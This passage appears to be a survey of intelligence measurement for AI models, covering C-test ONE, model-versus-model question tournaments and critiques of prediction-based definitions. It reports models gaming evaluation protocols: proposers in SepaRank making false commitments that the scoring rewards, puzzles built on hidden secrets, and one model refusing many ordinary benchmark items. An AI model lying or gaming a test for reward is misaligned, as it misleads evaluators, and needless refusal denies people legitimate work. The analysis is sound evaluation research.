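The snooker question shows how large an advantage the examiner can have over the examinee. It starts "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours run in order of the balls' values, from 1 to 7, and then repeat. The rule for each number is to multiply its position in the sequence by the ball's value, square the result, add up the digits, add the position, reverse the digits and halve the answer if it is even. For the fourth term, this gives 4 × 4 = 16, 16² = 256, 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 and 13 + 4 = 17, which reverses to 71 and is not halved because it is odd.

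Given the full rule as a hint, Qwen3-14B worked out all twelve requested terms. The rule took 290 bits to specify even given the 60 visible terms, and the working brought Kt to about 303 bits. Twelve examinee models saw the same 60 terms without the rule and made three attempts each, but none succeeded. Nearly all continued the colours correctly but got the numbers wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each gave the same wrong continuation at least once.

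A question at 201 bits distinguishes better among the strong models. Its program keeps two numbers, initially 1 and 3. At each step it outputs the chemical element whose atomic number is the smaller of the two, then doubles that number, subtracting 118 if the result exceeds 118. Several of the strongest models found the doubling and the subtraction but missed the second number. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 answered correctly on most attempts. Repeated blocks in the 60 visible terms may have helped them, because an examinee could copy these blocks without understanding the rule.

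### Results for twelve models

The twelve models tested ranged from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had to give the next five terms, and one error meant failure. The table shows the results for the 51 questions that Qwen3-14B certified.

| Difficulty | Questions | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 bits | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 bits | 6 | 50% | 67% |
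| 100–150 bits | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 bits | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 bits | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between Kt and success was −0.79 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.67). A correlation of −1 would mean that a harder question always had a lower success rate. The correlation was −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning as the reference machine and −0.53 with Qwen3-8B, which could not certify the hardest questions.

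These figures show that one can estimate a question's difficulty before anybody has solved it, but they do not show that Levin's running-time term matters. Without that term, the correlation is −0.78. Even the largest token allowance, 12,000, adds only 13.6 bits, far less than a hint of 200 bits. The number of characters in the full description with the lowest Kt score gives −0.70, and with 51 questions the data can't clearly separate Kt from several other measures of description length. Kt has a clearer advantage among the harder half of the questions, where its correlation with the success of the six strongest models is −0.48, against −0.31 for the length of the original rule. Hernández-Orallo keeps the running-time term because the theory requires it and because future tasks may need far more reasoning.

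A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results passes 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, has an ability of 143 bits. Hernández-Orallo compared these abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks. For the ten models in both lists, the rank correlation was +0.76. So a test of 51 sequences ranks models much as a large collection of benchmarks does, although ten models are too few to estimate the agreement precisely.

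Some individual scores are hard to interpret because the models didn't always answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 attempts, perhaps because its safety filters classified the sequences as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied about two fifths of Fable's answers. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens before answering in 73 of its 213 attempts. The software counted all missing answers as failures. Excluding the missing answers of the Claude models that had this fallback doesn't change the correlation of −0.79, but it could change a particular model's rank.

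### Questions beyond the strongest model

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model tested. Its fitted success rate falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified question is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the 190-bit gap between these levels a supra-intelligence window, where the test could still distinguish between models stronger than any tested so far.

The window contains only ten questions. Only three are above 255 bits, and none are between 303 and 380 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most attempts. With so few questions, its true success rate in the window could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the window may actually start higher.

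Two of the ten questions are also easier than their scores imply. Qwen3-14B needed hints that spelled out entire lists, including the days of the week in one and the colours of the rainbow in the other, but the six strongest models solved these questions in 78% and 61% of their attempts. The search for hints is never complete, so a measured Kt is only an upper bound on the true value, and further searching lowered it for both questions. The twelve models together solved each of the other eight questions in at most 19% of their attempts, and six of those eight combine at least five operations.

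The opposite error is also possible. "The first byte of the hash of n" is a short phrase, so the question would have a low Kt, but a hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no number of visible terms would give an examinee a clue. Such questions are absent because Qwen3-14B can't calculate a hash without running code and so can't certify them. A reference machine that could run code would need another safeguard. Hernández-Orallo suggests looking for rules with a low Kt that hardly falls when the machine is given the prefix.

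### What changes when culture defines simplicity

On the minimal machine of 1998, the sequence "William I, William II, Henry I" would be extremely complex because a program would have to spell out every name. In C-test ONE it is easy, because "the kings and queens of England" is a simple phrase and the model can produce the list from it. The questions can therefore draw on anything people have written about, and their difficulty matches common sense better. This also avoids searching through trillions of programs, because a language model can generate plausible descriptions directly. The computation run locally took about 400 hours on a modest graphics card.

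A language model is also a less arbitrary choice of reference machine than one with chess built in. The three reference machines ranked the twelve examinees almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, but they agree much less on the difficulty of individual questions. One question reverses the names of the months, keeps three letters of each and adds a number, as in "yra1" for January. Its difficulty is 50 bits on Qwen3-14B, 114 on Qwen3-8B and 128 on Phi-4-reasoning, because the hint "Month names reversed" was enough only for Qwen3-14B. The three models were also trained on similar text, so their agreement doesn't show how a machine with a different background would rank the examinees.

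As a result, C-test ONE is not universal. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that could measure an ape or an extraterrestrial, and this one could measure neither. Its questions are in English and lean towards Western culture, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges. A different reference machine could suit another language, but its scores would not be on the same scale.

Culture also mixes knowledge with reasoning. In the question about tastes, most of the rule is obvious, and a model with no knowledge of umami fails however well it reasons. Hernández-Orallo accepts this and wants to measure both. The results suggest that reasoning mattered more in practice. Success had a correlation of −0.60 with the number of operations the software requested for a question, but only −0.16 with the number of facts to recall. Models did worst on questions with many operations and few facts to recall, which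 are the most similar to those of the original C-test.

A language model now defines difficulty for other language models, which could also bias the scale. Hernández-Orallo gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning the 28 questions that both had certified. Each model's successes correlated more strongly with its own Kt values than with the other's, by 0.18 and 0.07. The two sets of values predicted the successes of the twelve regular examinees about equally well. The bias therefore seems small for other language models, but nobody has tested people on these questions, so whether the scale would work as well for them is unknown.

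Legg and Veness's complaint about the original C-test also applies to the new one. The examinee takes no actions and meets no other agents, so the test covers much less than the Legg-Hutter score or even AIQ. Hernández-Orallo proposes small games as the next step, with difficulty measured by the Kt of an adequate policy rather than the game's complexity. Legg and Hutter's intricate environment in which every policy is optimal would then have near-zero difficulty, because even the simplest policy is adequate there.

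## Tests in which AI models question one another

C-test ONE can certify a question only if its reference machine can answer it when given a hint. In *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that any test with a fixed scale eventually reaches a similar limit. Strong models soon reach the top of any human-written set of questions, and an examiner weaker than the examinees may not know which questions are both hard and answerable. They propose that the models write the questions and that each model's rating depend partly on how well its questions separate the other models.

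### Duels with answers a machine can check

In 1535, the Italian mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of his, while Fior solved none. Several recent tests use this format for language models. An early one, *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), had six models write short programs and ask one another what the programs would output. The study found that weaker models could reliably rank stronger ones, because running a program gives the correct answer even if the model that wrote it is mistaken about the output.

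In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), each puzzle is a function that returns true or false, and solving it means finding an input for which it returns true. A trivial example is "x × x equals 1,369", which 37 solves. The proposer must supply a solution with the puzzle, and a computer checks it by running the function. If the proposer's solution fails, the opponent gets the point. If it works but the opponent can't find a solution, the proposer gets the point. If both succeed, the round is a draw.

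Eighteen models played 918 duels of 14 rounds each. The model that proposed the puzzle won only 16% of the rounds. In 28% its own solution was wrong, and in 56% the opponent solved the puzzle. GPT-5.4 was the exception, winning 60% of its rounds as proposer.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, asked each of 19 models to write 30 maths problems and to attempt everyone else's. They rate the models with the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the solver's ability s and the problem's difficulty d:

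P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − s))

A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is two units higher succeeds 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems and came first overall. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as an author, so solving problems and writing them are partly separate skills.

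Software compares the answers in this test, but it can't check whether a problem makes sense. When a solver's answer differs from the author's, GPT-5.4, which is also a contestant, judges whether the problem is well posed and which answer is right. Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two models' decisions about which problems to keep matched in 97.5% of cases, so the choice of judge probably had little effect on the ranking. But the judge would be less reliable if the contestants were much stronger than it.

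Han and colleagues also object that a proposer can win a duel by using information that its opponent lacks. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and give the opponent the product to factor. The proposer already has the factors, but no opponent could find them in the time allowed.

The results of The Token Games suggest that this may happen in practice. The opponent failed on about 23% of the valid puzzles. On 5% of the valid puzzles, the author also failed when it was given its own puzzle again without its notes. So for roughly a fifth of the puzzles that the opponent failed to solve, the author couldn't find its own answer again. Henniger and Poesia attribute these cases to real difficulty, but a puzzle built backwards from a secret would give the same result. About half of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing and half of GPT-5.5's involved cryptography, both of which use functions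 that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

### Paying for disagreement

The protocol of Han and colleagues, SepaRank, replaces the single opponent with a panel of solvers. Each question goes through four steps:

1. The proposer writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer, which the solvers can't see.
2. Each solver reports the probability that the committed answer is "yes".
3. The proposer earns a reward for the spread of these probabilities.
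4. Each solver loses the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. This penalty is the Brier score, a common measure for weather forecasts.

If the solvers report p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, with an average of p̄, the proposer's reward is

4 × [(p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + … + (pₘ − p̄)²] / m

The part after the 4 is the variance. Multiplying by 4 makes the highest possible reward 1, which the proposer gets when half the panel is certain of "yes" and the other half is certain of "no".

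One question from the experiment asked whether Windsor, in Canada, is farther south than Detroit, in the United States. (It is.) Suppose four solvers report the following invented probabilities:

| Solver | Probability of "yes" | Loss if the committed answer is "yes" | Loss if it is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
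| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.295** | **0.395** |

The differences from the average are 0.35, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.35. Their squares add up to 0.37, so the variance is 0.0925 and the proposer earns 0.37, whichever answer it committed to. The solvers' losses do depend on that answer, but nobody checks whether it is true, so SepaRank needs no judge.

After each round, the protocol standardises the proposers' rewards and the solvers' losses across all the models, so that average performance counts as 0, and weights the two roles equally. Every five rounds, it makes successful models more likely to be chosen for later panels. Otherwise, proposers could earn steady rewards with questions that only separate the weakest models from the rest.

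### Why a secret should earn nothing

In a duel, a proposer could ask "What number am I thinking of?" and always win. The yes-or-no version is "Am I thinking of an even number?" A solver with no information does best to report 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the answer is. Reporting 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, or 0.41 on average. If all the solvers report 0.5, there is no spread and the proposer gets no reward. The proposer also gets no reward for a yes-or-no question about the factors of a huge number if none of the solvers can factor it.

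This defence works only if the solvers are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in the experiment, favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time and still reported high confidence. Its average loss was 0.388, so it would have done better answering 0.5 to every question. If four solvers answer 0.5 to the question about the even number and a fifth answers 1, the proposer earns 0.16 for a question that tests no knowledge.

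A proposer can also enlarge a small difference between solvers by combining questions. Suppose one solver is 95% sure of each of ten independent facts and another is 80% sure. If asked whether all ten are true, the first should report about 60% and the second about 11%. With only these two on the panel, the reward rises from 0.02 for a single fact to 0.24 for all ten. Han and colleagues accept that this may be a fair way to make a question harder, and they didn't see any model do it.

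### Eleven models and ten games

Han and colleagues ran SepaRank with 11 models from five companies. The models played ten 20-round games in each of two versions, and in every round each model proposed one question to a panel of five solvers. In the first version, the proposer wrote a short Python program that returns 0 or 1, and the solvers had to predict the bit the proposer had committed to. In the second, the proposer wrote a question in ordinary language.

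In the program version, GPT-5.5 came first with a total score of +12.9 (95% confidence interval ±1.5), followed by GPT-5.4 with +9.7 (±1.8) and Qwen 3.7-Max with +3.3 (±2.8). GPT-4o-mini came last with −6.9 (±2.2). The version with ordinary questions gave nearly the same ranking (rank correlation 0.93), but the results were noisier. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 were again the top two, but their scores were statistically indistinguishable, as were those of many other models with neighbouring scores.

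The scores correlated at +0.94 with the models' average on existing benchmarks. The correlation with individual benchmarks was highest for Winogrande, a test of common sense (+0.95), and lowest for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems (+0.61). Han and colleagues also calculated a common factor, the single number per model that best accounts for its results on all the benchmarks. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this idea in 1904, when he noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A version of SepaRank in which the models could reason before answering correlated at +0.95 with this factor, matching the highest correlation of any benchmark.

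With only 11 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.94 is about 0.78 to 0.98 by the usual approximation. The models range from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, and almost any reasonable test would rank those two correctly. Agreement among several models of similar strength would be better evidence.

To save money, Han and colleagues ran every model in the main experiment with as little reasoning as its settings allowed, which for some was none. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro improved when they were allowed to reason, so their low ranks in the main experiment partly reflect the settings.

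### What false commitments earned

In the program version, 87% of the committed answers matched what the program returned. The other 13% earned their proposers 2.4 times as much on average. GPT-5.5, the overall winner, made false commitments most often, 41% of the time. One of its programs relied on a quirk of Python. The special value NaN ("not a number") is not equal to itself, but a list containing it is equal to itself. GPT-5.5 committed to the true answer for this program in one game and the false answer in another.

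Han and colleagues suggest that false commitments score well because they divide the solvers who work out the program's output from those who expect a trick. This is plausible, but the solvers can't see the commitment when they answer, so a lie can influence them only through what they have learned from earlier rounds. The figure of 2.4 has at least two other possible explanations. Some of the false commitments may be honest mistakes about hard programs, which would probably divide the solvers as well. GPT-5.5 also made nearly three in ten of the false commitments, and its questions might have scored well anyway.

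In any case, the scoring gives proposers a reason to lie. In the Windsor example, a false commitment raises the solvers' average loss from 0.295 to 0.395. The proposer doesn't answer its own question, so its rivals fall behind it when the protocol standardises the losses.

Claude Opus 4.8 took the opposite approach. It was the third-best solver but came fifth in the program version because it scored very little as a proposer. Its commitments were accurate 97.5% of the time, and 92% of its programs contained comments, which often explained the calculation, so the solvers tended to agree. A low score as a proposer may therefore mean that a model can't write hard questions or that it isn't trying to. Measures of goal-directedness have the same ambiguity.

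### Predicting the proposer instead of the answer

In the version with reasoning, the solvers could see a pseudonym for the model that wrote each question and write out their thoughts before answering. In some of these written thoughts, they predicted the proposer's habits and ignored the truth. One model, under the name Dave, had asked whether the current year was 2025 and committed to "yes", then did the same for 2026. When the question about 2025 came back, Kimi K2.7 reported a probability of 1 because Dave always committed to "yes" on questions about the year.

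Another proposer, Judy, asked whether the player's name was on a list of five names. GPT-5.5 noticed that Judy had previously committed to "no" whenever the list left out "Judy", so it predicted "no". Such questions exploit a gap in the protocol, because the true answer can differ for each solver. Solvers who answer truthfully about themselves will then disagree even if they are equally able, which earns the proposer the reward.

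However, lying doesn't help a proposer if no solver can predict the lies. A model called Erin asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Qwen 3.7-Max concluded that Erin's commitments were unpredictable and reported 0.5. If every solver reported 0.5, Erin would earn nothing. A proposer in SepaRank does best if some solvers can predict it and others can't, unlike the evader in Hibbard's bit-guessing game, which does best if no one can.

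These records show that some AI models do model other agents, but not how much this contributes to their scores. The losses in the program version allow a rough estimate. A solver that could work out what every program returns, and knew that 87% of commitments were accurate but not which ones, should give each program's output a probability of 0.87. Its average loss would then be 0.87 × 0.13, or about 0.113. Claude Opus 4.8 had an average loss of 0.095, so it seems to have had some idea of which commitments would be false, perhaps because it recognised a trick from an earlier round or noticed that a program's author might have misjudged its output. But this gap of about 0.02 is small compared with the difference of nearly 0.3 between Opus and GPT-4o-mini, which probably comes mostly from knowledge, skill at following code, and calibration.

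The correlations with ordinary benchmarks suggest the same, since those benchmarks contain no other agents to predict. Writing a question that divides the panel should require more insight into other models, but a proposer can also copy a question that has already worked. In the version with ordinary questions, the share of duplicates rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. The scores also depend on which models take part, as in any test where other agents are part of the task.

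In the program version, one could separate the ability to predict programs from the ability to predict proposers by scoring the solvers twice on the same programs. The solvers would predict the proposer's committed answer in one set of rounds and the program's actual output in the other. If a solver did better relative to its rivals at the first task than at the second, the difference would be due to its predictions about the proposers.

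## Is success at prediction and reward the same as general intelligence?

Most of the measures so far score an agent on how much reward it collects or how well it predicts. Critics doubt that either amounts to general intelligence, but they disagree about what is missing. We can compare their views by imagining a perfect forecaster, which always gives the right probabilities for what will happen next but never acts.

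### A perfect forecaster that never acts

This forecaster would get the highest possible score in Hibbard's guessing game, because its forecasts count as its moves. It would score exactly 0 on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric reference machines, because an agent that never acts ignores its rewards.

Hutter's work suggests that the gap between these results is easy to close. If the forecaster also knows what would happen after each possible action, a short rule turns it into an ideal agent. The agent forecasts the total reward of every course of action and takes the best one. AIXI works this way, and it learns only as a predictor. Hibbard's case for prediction is that success often depends on outguessing opponents.

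Forecasting what will happen doesn't require knowing what would happen after each possible action. A forecaster could perfectly predict the rewards of someone who always presses the left button while knowing nothing about the right one. Finding the best plan can also require a long search. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and checking a billion per second would take over 3,000 years. A defender of the view that prediction is enough for intelligence can reply that people and chess programs avoid most of this search by predicting which plans are promising, so better prediction makes the search shorter. Even then, the forecaster needs a goal, which prediction alone doesn't provide.

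### Benefiting from predictions

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions using four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good scientific definition should stay close to ordinary usage, be exact, lead to new results and be simple. Defining intelligence as predictive ability does well on the last two but departs from ordinary usage. Under this definition, two people who both expect rain are equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella. A weather forecasting system also counts as intelligent.

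Chen's alternative, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction." The benefit must come from the prediction, so winning a bet by luck doesn't count. Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. In one example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses while they are cheap and rents them out at harvest time. Both made the same forecast, but the second person thought of a more profitable action.

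Chen suggests using simulated worlds to test both abilities. An examiner could ask a laundry robot when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in, then check how wet they are at the end. The perfect forecaster would answer every question correctly but fail the second check, because it would leave the clothes in the rain.

It is unclear how intelligent this makes the forecaster, because Chen states the definition in words and gives no rule for combining the two abilities. With a prediction score of 1 and a gainability score of 0, the forecaster would get 0 if we multiplied the scores and a half if we averaged them. Chen also allows that someone who predicts inaccurately could be highly intelligent by thinking of many possible actions, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that benefits come from accurate predictions.

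Another difficulty is that what counts as a benefit depends on the agent's values. Chen accepts this, arguing that the everyday idea of intelligence is also partly subjective and that an agent can benefit by helping its family. But an examiner who wants comparable scores has to set the goal, as in the laundry test, and this brings back the problem of a fixed reward. The test then measures reward, along with how well the agent answers questions about the weather. The hypothesis adds to the Legg-Hutter score a requirement that success come from prediction, which is hard to check from behaviour alone.

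### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, measure how tightly an agent and its surroundings constrain each other. Let S be what the agent observes, A its action and S′ the outcome. Their measure, bi-predictability, is

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something certain has an entropy of 0. MI, or mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing the observation and action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. MI can't exceed the entropy of the outcome or the joint entropy of the observation and action, so it is at most half their sum, and P is at most 1/2.

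In the following toy cases, each observation is a fair coin toss.

| Action | Outcome | H(S) | H(A) | H(S′) | MI | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Repeats the observation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A separate coin toss | Records observation and action | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Copies the observation | Records observation and action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| A separate coin toss | Shows only whether the two match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

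Hafez and colleagues found that P was about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for 21 trained agents controlling a simulated running robot. They attribute the lower value to agency, because when an agent responds to what it observes, the link between observation and action takes up part of the total. The toy agent that copies its observation shows this effect. But P is also 1/3 when the action ignores the observation and the outcome shows only whether they match, so a value near 1/3 is not a reliable sign of agency.

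The measure may be more useful for detecting disturbances. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, disturbed the running robot in 168 trials, for instance by adding noise to its sensors. A monitor based on P and three related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, while one based on reward detected 44%. The first monitor had four chances to raise an alarm and the second only one, which may explain part of the difference. But P alone reacted in less than half the time that reward took.

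P leaves out too much to be a good measure of intelligence. The formula contains no reward, so an agent that always does the opposite of what it should can score the same as one that always acts correctly. The formula doesn't contain the agent's forecasts either. If a perfect forecaster watched a fully predictable world, P could reach its maximum of 1/2, and its value would be the same if a stone replaced the forecaster. In conversations between language models, P tracked the similarity of successive messages in 29 of 34 conditions, but it tracked their quality, as judged by another model, in only 15.

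Hafez and colleagues don't equate P with intelligence. They require an intelligent system to learn, monitor its own P, and change what it can observe or do when P shows a problem. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. That conclusion follows largely from the requirement to monitor P, which no designer had a reason to build in before. Their condition for agency is also odd. It requires that the observed state not fully determine the action, so a chess program that always plays the move it rates highest would not count as an agent.

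### Skill gained from limited experience

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone says little about intelligence, because a designer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks of

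skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a game. Program A started with 10 units of relevant knowledge and needed 40 units of experience, while program B started with 200 and needed 300. A scores ten times as high as B on Chollet's measure because its knowledge and experience total 50 units and B's total 500. Slow learning also lowers the Legg-Hutter score, because a slow learner misses early rewards, but starting knowledge doesn't lower it. If B's knowledge lets it win from the first round, B collects more reward than A. The perfect forecaster would do badly on Chollet's measure even if it acted, because it starts with all the knowledge it will ever need.

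Chen objects that the definition wrongly assumes a constant rate of learning, when people learn at changing speeds. One student may reach 90% sooner while another overtakes on the way to 99%. But the definition doesn't have to assume a constant rate, since one can fix a level of skill and compare the experience needed to reach it. The ranking may then depend on the chosen level, much as the ranking of two reward-seeking agents may depend on how many rounds count.

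Chen also finds the approach too centred on people, because Chollet wants to benchmark AI against human intelligence. Chollet argues that human intelligence is itself highly specialised, so a useful comparison needs a shared range of tasks. The approach is hard to apply to large language models because nobody knows how to measure their relevant prior knowledge.

The ARC puzzles are meant to avoid this problem by relying on basic notions such as objects and counting. In the original format, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of passive fluid intelligence, and ARC-AGI-3 as a test of adapting to new interactive environments. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026 and gives agents no rules and no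 stated goal.

Scores rose quickly during 2026:

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 competition | 2025 winner | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 competition | Fields Model, 2026 winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 competition | Tufa Labs, 2026 winner | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider's adapter | 100% |

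A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, manages its memory and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% result from September 2026, when the model could carry forward notes it chose to keep. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports the 99.9% result with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its scores when it could keep its previous reasoning and compress its history. It solved all six levels of one game, although no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

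When we measure behaviour, the model with each harness counts as a different agent. Under Chollet's definition, it also matters what the harness contributes. A general memory is useful for almost any task, whereas hints about the games would count as extra prior knowledge.

These results count against Chen's claim that current AI agents can only react to inputs, since a system that reacted without planning would be unlikely to finish unfamiliar games. They don't show that the agents would score high on Chollet's own measure. An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on which levels an agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline, so it rewards one kind of efficiency. But it leaves out whatever the model learned in training that helps with such puzzles, which Chollet includes in his denominator. ARC Prize also reports the cost of computing, which was $26,000 for the 62.7%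 result, but this doesn't measure the amount of experience.

### Coping with too little knowledge and time

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, an intelligent system has limited computing power, must often answer before it has finished thinking, and may meet a task that nobody prepared it for. A calculator that follows a complete procedure for multiplication needs no intelligence, however accurate it is. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so in Wang's view it doesn't face the difficulty that intelligence exists to deal with.

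Wang's definition seems to imply that a system can become less intelligent by getting a bigger computer. A chess program that could search every possible game would no longer need to cope with a shortage of computing resources. Wang can answer that a finite system always faces other tasks for which its resources are insufficient, so the bigger computer only changes which tasks require intelligence. The definition also doesn't provide a scale for comparing the intelligence of two adaptive systems.

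Hutter's recent work partly supports Wang's emphasis. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a learner with unlimited resources can settle on a universal prior at the start, while one with limited resources must keep finding new candidate programs, so its preferences among explanations build up over time. The ideal theory leaves open how such a learner should search for these programs.

### The weakest hypothesis or the shortest

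Michael Timothy Bennett accepts that intelligence involves generalising from few examples but rejects the preference for short programs. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Bennett proposes choosing the weakest hypothesis that gives the correct results on the known examples. The weakness of a statement is the size of its extension, roughly the number of more detailed statements that include it. "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday or Friday" is longer than "Monday" but weaker, because it leaves more possibilities open.

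Bennett's argument is about how many future tasks a hypothesis can handle. In a simplified version, suppose a later task may require any combination of ten further decisions, with every combination equally likely. A hypothesis that allows eight of these decisions is adequate for 2⁸ of the 2¹⁰ combinations, or a quarter. One that allows only five is adequate for 2⁵ of them, or about 3%. A hypothesis that permits everything would allow all ten, but it doesn't qualify if it fails to rule out mistakes in the known examples.

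Bennett proves that if tasks are uniformly distributed, no rule for choosing hypotheses is more sample-efficient than choosing the weakest. In experiments on binary arithmetic that Bennett published in 2023, the weakest hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest ones. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) explains why short hypotheses often seem to work. Systems with limited space have reason to use short forms for weak constraints, so shortness and generalisation are correlated without one causing the other.

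The usual defence of short hypotheses is that there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or less, so at most about a million have descriptions of 20 bits or less. A predictor that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 7 in 10 billion chance of getting 200 independent examples right. The chance that any of a million such predictors would pass is therefore below one in a thousand, so a short rule that fits all 200 examples is probably good.

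This argument works for any code chosen before seeing the data, even one that gives weak hypotheses the shortest names, so short descriptions don't have to be simple in any deeper sense. Ebtekar and colleagues make the related point that any prior is a preference for short descriptions in some language. Bennett's rule and the shortest-description rule can therefore agree in a suitable language.

The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is harder to defend, because it depends on how one divides the world into tasks, much as the simplicity prior depends on a reference machine. Weakness also gives less guidance when a task requires one exact answer. For example, after 2, 4, 6, 8, the rule that continues with 10 and the polynomial that continues with 58 each allow only one number at every position. They therefore tie in the simplified count, although most people would strongly prefer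 10.

Two works by other authors suggest a more modest reading of Bennett's experiment. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that a preference for simplicity helps only as far as it reflects real features of the subject. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) warns that researchers often start with a mathematical property, such as smoothness, and then call it simplicity to make preferring it seem justified. The same caution applies to weakness. The experiment is good evidence that weakness suits binary arithmetic in Bennett's notation, but whether it suits other subjects has to be tested separately.

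### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up each reply in a table of all sensible conversations up to a certain length. He argued that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, even if nobody could tell its replies from a person's. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and no test of behaviour alone can define it.

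If actions, observations and rewards come from finite lists, a finite lookup table can come arbitrarily close to the maximum Legg-Hutter score, even though no such table can prepare a machine for infinitely many environments of unlimited length. Total reward is at most 1, so all but a tiny part of the expected reward of AIXI, the agent with the maximum score, comes by some round T. A machine that follows a table of AIXI's moves for the first T rounds and then does nothing scores almost as much.

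Hibbard's ranking excludes finite tables because only the guesses after some point matter. For example, a machine that always guesses 0 once its table runs out never learns to predict an evader that always plays 1. Chollet's measure would give the table a low score because all its skill comes from prior knowledge. Wang could say that the table already has all the knowledge it needs, so it never faces the conditions that call for intelligence.

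Legg and Hutter accept that Block's lookup table would score highly, but this matters little in practice. With ten possible inputs per round, a table for 100 rounds needs about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine with a high score must generate its moves from something far smaller, so it must exploit regularities. However, Block's example concerns what intelligence is, so it needs only to be logically possible. It gives no reason to distrust a high score as evidence about machines that someone could build.

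### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models offer a practical test of how much prediction can achieve, because they are first trained to predict the next token. If this training approximated Solomonoff induction, the models' broad abilities would be evidence for Hutter's view that general intelligence depends on universal prediction.

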